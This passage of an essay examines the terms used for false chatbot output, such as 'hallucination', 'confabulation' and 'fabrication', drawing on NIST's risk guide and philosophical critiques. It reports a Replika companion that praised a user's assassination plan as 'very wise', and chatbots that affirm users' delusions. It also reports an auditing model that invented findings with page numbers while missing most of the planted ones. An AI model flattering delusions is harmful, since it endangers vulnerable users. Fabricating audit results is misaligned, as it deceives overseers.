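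The same design could test for stigma. After reading, people could answer standard social-distance questions, such as whether they would be happy to work with someone who hears voices. A comparison group would read a story with no AI in it.

One word in one story would probably have a small effect, so the study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

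$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the size of the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, requires about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,600. A study of 50 people per group that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the words are harmless. Even a large study would measure only the effect of reading the word once, whereas the critics are worried about years of repetition.

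### How people can "hallucinate with" a chatbot

Osler sets aside the dispute over metaphors. She argues that most people who discuss AI hallucinations picture a chatbot hallucinating *at* us, producing a falsehood that we may or may not believe. She is more interested in how we can come to hallucinate *with* a chatbot, by relying on it to help us remember, plan and make sense of our lives.

Osler's argument uses the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use. In 1998, Andy Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that stores past conversations. Its list of Otto's favourite places in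 New York includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. If the chatbot also generates a picture of Otto there, he may come to remember a visit.

Osler attributes the error to the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot. The example also makes the clinical terms harder to apply. If Otto told a nurse about his visit to the Yankee Museum, she would probably take it for a confabulation caused by his illness. She would be right that the memory was false and that Otto was sincere, but the detail about the museum would have come from the chatbot.

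In Osler's other main case, the false belief starts with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he described himself as an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise". After his arrest, a psychiatric assessment found that he was psychotic, with delusions and auditory hallucinations.

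Sarai did not have to invent a fact to do harm, and a test for false output would not record a reply like "That's very wise." Osler thinks Chail used the chatbot to develop and store his plan, as he might have used a journal, but that it also answered him like a companion. People often check what is real by asking someone else, as Osler does when she hears a ringing noise and asks her partner whether it is only her tinnitus. A chatbot that agrees with everything can make users feel they have checked their beliefs this way when they have not.

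Most of Osler's examples are not hallucinations by the clinical definitions. Otto has a false memory, and Chail's belief that he was an assassin was a delusion. Osler acknowledges that she uses the word loosely and that readers can take her argument to be about delusions only. The example closest to a shared hallucination is hypothetical. A person on drugs hears knocking that isn't there and asks a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot answers as if the knocking were real.

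It is also uncertain how much the chatbot influenced Chail. People with delusions seldom act on them, and Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have made his beliefs feel real enough to act on. She presents this as speculation, and a single case cannot confirm it. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, describes similar cases as familiar illness in a modern form. But it agrees that chatbots make it easier for a delusion to find support, because they too often agree with users instead of testing what is real. PsySSA describes a 26-year-old in Canada who came to believe, after months of intensive conversations with a chatbot, that his reality was a simulation. He needed hospital treatment.

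This is a more direct danger to people with psychosis than the stigma of a shared word. It also makes responsibility harder to assign. The court sentenced Chail, and the plan was still his even though a chatbot had helped to sustain his belief. But a company that designs a companion to be agreeable can foresee that some of its users will have delusions.

Better fact-checking would solve only part of the problem. Osler points out that a chatbot usually can't verify what people tell it about their own lives. If she asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it assumes the vault exists and offers advice. She also doubts that companies will discourage such personal conversations, because they build users' trust and bring them back.

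## Which words institutions and researchers use, and the case for dropping both

The best-known official use of "confabulation" for false output is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), a guide to the risks of generative AI. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Confabulation is the second of the guide's twelve risks, after easier access to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

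### NIST's definition

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context. The North and Thomas reference and a translation that turns a boy into a girl both count. Claude's story about carrying the 1 probably counts too, because NIST mentions false reasoning that a system gives to justify an answer.

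This definition is much broader than either of the technical ones based on repeated questions. A wrong birthday is a confabulation for NIST whether the model gives the same date every time or a new one. The closest match is an older definition of "hallucination" from 2023, by Zhang and colleagues, which Maleki and colleagues included in their collection. It covers plausible output that deviates from the user's input, the earlier context or known facts. NIST uses "confabulation" for the same concept, with the same three parts.

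NIST gives its reason in a footnote, where it reports that some commenters thought "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphise generative AI. NIST treats anthropomorphism as a risk in its own right. The public draft of April 2024 put the point more strongly.

| | Draft, April 2024 | Final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects to the other words | NIST itself ("We note that...") | "Some commenters" |
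| What the other words imply | Human characteristics and, according to some, consciousness and intentional deceit | Human characteristics |
| When systems confabulate | When trying to meet "the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt" | "In response to prompts" |
| Why they confabulate | Training to predict the next word, not an inherent flaw of language models | A natural result of how generative models are designed |

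In both explanations in the last row, false output comes from the prediction of text. But a reader might conclude from the draft that better training will solve the problem, and from the final version that it will last as long as models keep this design.

In the draft, NIST does not say which word implies what, but presumably "hallucination" implies consciousness and "fabrication" implies deceit. Neither version explains why the same objection does not apply to "confabulation", which also describes conscious patients. "Confabulation" does not suggest deceit, but it does suggest sincerity, which is just as human. "Fabrication" is arguably more neutral, because people say that factories fabricate steel parts without supposing that the machinery has a mind.

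The best defence of NIST's choice is that few people know the clinical meaning of "confabulation", so most readers will rely on the definition they are given. That works for a risk manager reading the guide but less well in a newspaper, and it will stop working if the word becomes common. NIST could also have kept "hallucination" and defined it just as carefully.

### What other institutions and researchers write

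OpenAI considered the same objection but kept "hallucination". In a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, quoted by Pantsar and Fabry, the company acknowledged that the word may suggest anthropomorphism and give people a wrong idea of how the model learned. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since a company in a competitive market may prefer not to say that its product makes mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but it would not explain why FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, uses the word too, as it has no chatbot to protect.

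Researchers also still use "hallucination." *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey from August 2026, applies it to problems that stem from biased or conflicting training data, the training itself, or an ambiguous prompt. *When Auditors Fabricate*, from September, has "hallucination" in its subtitle but mostly uses "fabrication" to describe what the model did. In October, Kim and colleagues kept "hallucination" as the general term and used "confabulation" for one type.

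A few papers can't show how common each word is. The larger reviews can't either, because Maleki's team and Kim's team both found papers by searching for "hallucination" and would have missed any that avoided the word.

Researchers' stated preferences look different from their practice. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey of researchers in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication", while others favoured "confabulation". Kim and colleagues do not say what the question was or how many people answered it. Respondents may have been choosing a replacement for "hallucination" from a list, which would not show whether they thought it needed replacing. Even a random sample of 200 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the two decimal places probably overstate the survey's precision.

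Taken at face value, the figure shows that "fabrication" is popular, but about 60% still did not choose it. It is also easier to say that one prefers a word than to use it in a title, where it may mean that fewer people find the paper.

### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

Maleki and colleagues found their 333 definitions among 3,753 records going back to 2013. Only about 50 date from before 2023, so most appeared in the first nine months of that year, just after the release of ChatGPT. More than half came from papers on academic work (88) or health (82). Four came from papers on machine translation, where the word had an established technical use.

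Even the translation papers define "hallucination" differently. One describes it as fluent output that is irrelevant to the input, another as fluent but inadequate output, and a third as abnormal output unrelated to the source. A fluent translation that leaves out half a sentence might be a hallucination by the second description but not by the first. The press has used the word more broadly still. Maleki and colleagues list a *Forbes* article that used "AI hallucination" for people's unrealistic ideas about achieving human-level AI.

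Many of the definitions concern only the output, but a few describe a mind. In one, from a health paper, the model states something that it "falsely believes to be correct". Another calls hallucination a "distortion of perception" in language models. These cases are isolated and may be loosely worded. But one would expect researchers to be most careful when writing a definition, so the cases still show that the metaphor is not completely dead among them.

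The problem continued after 2023. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, surveyed 64 studies published between 2019 and 2024 in which people judged whether text contained hallucinations. The definitions, terms and methods of judging all varied substantially. This variation also complicates the testing of automatic detectors, because researchers test them against human judgement. A detector that agrees with one team's judges may do badly with another's.

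A new word would not necessarily fix this. Several papers in Maleki and colleagues' table of alternatives proposed a term without defining it. Those that defined "fabrication" disagreed about its meaning. One applied it only to invented information that was not in the training data. Another applied it to any ChatGPT output that is cogent but "not necessarily true", a definition that would include many true sentences.

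Even so, they favour "fabrication", "hasty generalization" and "stochastic parroting", which means repeating patterns from the training text without understanding them. They are less keen on "confabulation" and "delusion", because both keep the link with mental illness. Like "bullshit", "stochastic parroting" is limited because it applies equally to correct and false references.

### Three ways a metaphor can fail

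Pantsar and Fabry think the search for a better metaphor is a mistake. Some critics replaced "hallucination" with "confabulation", and others replaced that with "bullshit". All three words describe a computer program in terms of a human mind, and Pantsar and Fabry argue that none of them helps anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong.

Their argument uses conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. According to the theory, a metaphor helps us understand one subject, the target, by matching parts of it with parts of a more familiar subject, the source. In "I'm a little rusty today", the source is machines and the target is the mind. Rust corresponds to lack of practice, and a machine that runs badly to a person who thinks slowly.

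They describe three ways in which this can go wrong.

1. The source and the target are too unlike. "Snakes are just big worms" is a bad metaphor because it leaves out that a snake can kill you.
2. Nobody knows a workable way to match the parts. They give "mathematics is poetry" as an example. There may be a way to match the two, but they know of no good one.
3. The source is unclear. "Life is hell" tells us little about life, because religions describe hell in very different ways and most people understand life better.

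The table shows how they apply these tests.

| Test | "Hallucination" | "Confabulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source enough like the target? | No. Only something with conscious perception can hallucinate, and there is no evidence that chatbots have it | No. A chatbot has no personal past to misremember and is not trying to make sense of events in its life |
| Can the parts be matched? | No. Hallucination happens in perception, whereas writing an answer is a kind of action | They do not say that it fails this test |
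| Is the source clear? | No. Definitions differ between disciplines, cultures and periods | No, unless writers restrict the word to false memories |

They add that restricting "confabulation" to false memories solves one problem but makes another worse. Edwards's version of the term as filling a gap in memory is clear enough, but it depends on a kind of memory that chatbots don't have.

The first test, as Pantsar and Fabry apply it, rules out too much. They accept the comparison of minds with machines, even though a mind has no parts that could rust. If a difference in kind between the two systems were enough to make a metaphor fail, "I'm a little rusty" would fail too. A metaphor works if the two things are alike in the respect the speaker has in mind. For "confabulation", that can be the plausible false account and the lack of a working check, and a chatbot can share both even though it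 has no childhood to remember. Pantsar and Fabry could reply that false remembering is central to confabulation, whereas corrosion is not central to being out of practice. That is true of Korsakoff patients, but less true of the shoppers who gave false reasons for choosing stockings.

The matching test is a stronger objection to "hallucination", at least for a model that works only with text. Pantsar and Fabry allow some parts to go unmatched and one part of the source to correspond to several parts of the target. With "confabulation", the doctor's question corresponds to the prompt, the patient's story to the false answer, and the failed check to the model's failure to refuse. Nothing obvious corresponds to the patient's sincerity, but the test allows for that. With "hallucination", the missing stimulus has no natural counterpart when a chatbot invents a reference, though it does when Whisper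 transcribes speech from a silent recording. Pantsar and Fabry say their points extend to systems that handle sound and images, but this one does not extend easily.

Most useful words are somewhat vague. "Machine" covers both a clock and a steam engine, and doctors can disagree about what causes confabulation while agreeing that a patient who describes a trip to the market that never happened is confabulating. Still, the vagueness has done some harm, because it allowed two conflicting technical definitions of "confabulation".

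In a footnote, Pantsar and Fabry suggest that three failures are some evidence against taking any metaphor for chatbot mistakes from the human mind. Three is a small sample, and computing has borrowed other terms from psychology without much trouble. Their own account of chatbots mentions "self-attention", the step in which a model weighs the words of a text against one another, and few engineers worry that the term implies a person concentrating. The confusion over "hallucination" may come less from the word's psychological origin than from its lack of an agreed mathematical definition, which "attention" has.

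### Whether it is only a way of speaking

Pantsar and Fabry give four replies to the objection that the choice of word matters little. According to this objection, if "hallucination" helps some people understand that chatbots make things up, a philosopher's doubts about the metaphor are no reason to stop using it.

- People who defend one metaphor attack the others, so they evidently think that the choice matters.
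- Metaphors guide research. In the psychology of attention, according to work they cite, metaphors have decided which phenomena researchers study and what counts as evidence.
- Some users may take the words literally and come to believe that a chatbot has beliefs or feelings. They might then rely on it for emotional advice as they would on a person.
- Over time, people may become worse at telling what humans can do from what machines can do.

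The first reply shows only that scholars care about the words. The second is the most convincing because the conflicting definitions of confabulation illustrate its point. The last two are plausible but untested.

Removing three words also seems unlikely to remove the temptation. Freire and colleagues point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already casts ChatGPT as a speaker. They are cautious about how much grammar matters, but "ChatGPT was wrong about the paper" has the same structure. To avoid that structure, a writer would have to make the output the subject every time.

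A second objection is that people use these words in their everyday senses, so it is unfair to judge the words by their psychiatric definitions. Pantsar and Fabry answer that researchers ought to use the more precise concept when one exists. They add that ordinary people don't agree on everyday meanings. Experiments have found that people differ in how they understand "vision", "pain" and "lying", so they probably don't share one idea of hallucination. But people can disagree about hard cases, such as whether a misleading true statement is a lie, and still understand one another when they call someone a liar.

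In place of the metaphors, they suggest plain descriptions such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" and "wrong". They have reservations even about "error", because in software engineering it usually means a flaw in the program's development, and they consider some false answers unavoidable in a system built to be right most of the time. They think "issue" may be more accurate. This hardly seems like progress, since "issue" is vaguer than "hallucination" and would suit a company that wanted to play down its product's faults.

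### What a metaphor can still offer

Pantsar and Fabry end by reasonably asking what a metaphor adds that a plain description does not. One answer is that people already know the word. According to Maleki and colleagues, "hallucinate" was the word of the year for 2023, and Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for it. Even NIST notes that confabulations are "colloquially" known as hallucinations or fabrications, presumably because many readers would not otherwise recognize the topic.

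Another answer is that researchers need to find one another's work. Someone who wants to read about false output can search for "hallucination" and get thousands of papers. A search for "wrong" or "inaccurate" would be useless because so many scientific papers contain those words. A search for "fabrication" would also return papers about making microchips.

"Hallucination" is also an imperfect search term. Maleki and colleagues had to exclude papers on the voices that patients hear and on "hallucinating" sharp faces from blurred ones. In PubMed, searching for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Hallucination" as separate terms found 103 papers, while a combined search for "AI+hallucination" found three. Psychiatrists looking for research on patients now have to sort through papers on chatbots. These problems are a reason to add a more precise keyword while keeping "hallucination", since dropping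 the word entirely would cut a paper off from most of the earlier work.

One answer to the case for dropping both words is that a metaphor can suggest hypotheses to test. Kim and colleagues took both of their error types, confabulation and semantic illusion, from research on people. They used the comparison to predict which repairs would work on which errors, and their tests partly supported the predictions.

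A sceptic can reply that the words were unnecessary once the predictions existed. Kim and colleagues could have run the same experiments with the two types called "recoverable" and "unrecoverable" errors, and perhaps fewer readers would have confused their "confabulation" with somebody else's. Metaphors can also suggest bad hypotheses. The idea that language models resemble a left hemisphere without a right one also came from the word "confabulation", and it has not been productive so far. So a metaphor may be more useful for planning a study than for reporting its results.

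### "Error", "fabrication" and "misinformation"

Plain words also differ from one another. Suppose a student finds "A Theory of Economic History" by North and Thomas in a list of references from ChatGPT, and a librarian tells her in one word what is wrong with the reference.

| Word | What it tells the student | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Error" | Something in the reference is wrong | Whether a correct version exists |
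| "Fabrication" | The reference is invented | How it came about, and that some of its parts are real |
| "Misinformation" | It is false and could mislead others | Whether ChatGPT invented it or copied it from somewhere |

Calling a made-up reference an "error" is accurate but could waste a student's afternoon. References often have a wrong year or page number, so she might reasonably search other volumes of the *Journal of Economic History* for the paper. If the reference were called a "fabrication", she would know to stop looking. But people also use "fabrication" for deliberate invention. In the rules on research misconduct that Emsley drew on, it means making up data or results. A student who hears that ChatGPT fabricated a paper may think it meant to fool her, although "the reference is fabricated" suggests this less strongly than "ChatGPT fabricated it".

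"Misinformation" is the least helpful of the three here, because it emphasizes how a falsehood spreads, while the student wants to know where it came from. NIST uses the word for false content that people unintentionally produce or spread, and treats confabulation as one of its possible causes. By that usage, ChatGPT confabulated the reference, and it becomes misinformation if the student puts it in her bibliography and others copy it. NIST reserves "disinformation" for cases where someone intends to deceive or cause harm.

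None of the three words suits every kind of false output. "Fabrication" doesn't fit when a model miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" or says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. "Error" covers those cases, but it also covers every other kind of false output, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

*When Auditors Fabricate* describes a case that needs more than one term. Researchers planted out-of-place phrases, such as "dolphin choir", in a set of documents and asked a model to find them. When the model had to check a large batch at once, it reported phrases that were in none of the documents, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave a page number and a supposed original text for each. "Fabrication" is the right word for these reports, and "inaccurate" would be an understatement. But the model also missed 140 of the 144 planted phrases, which a count of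 its fabrications would not include.
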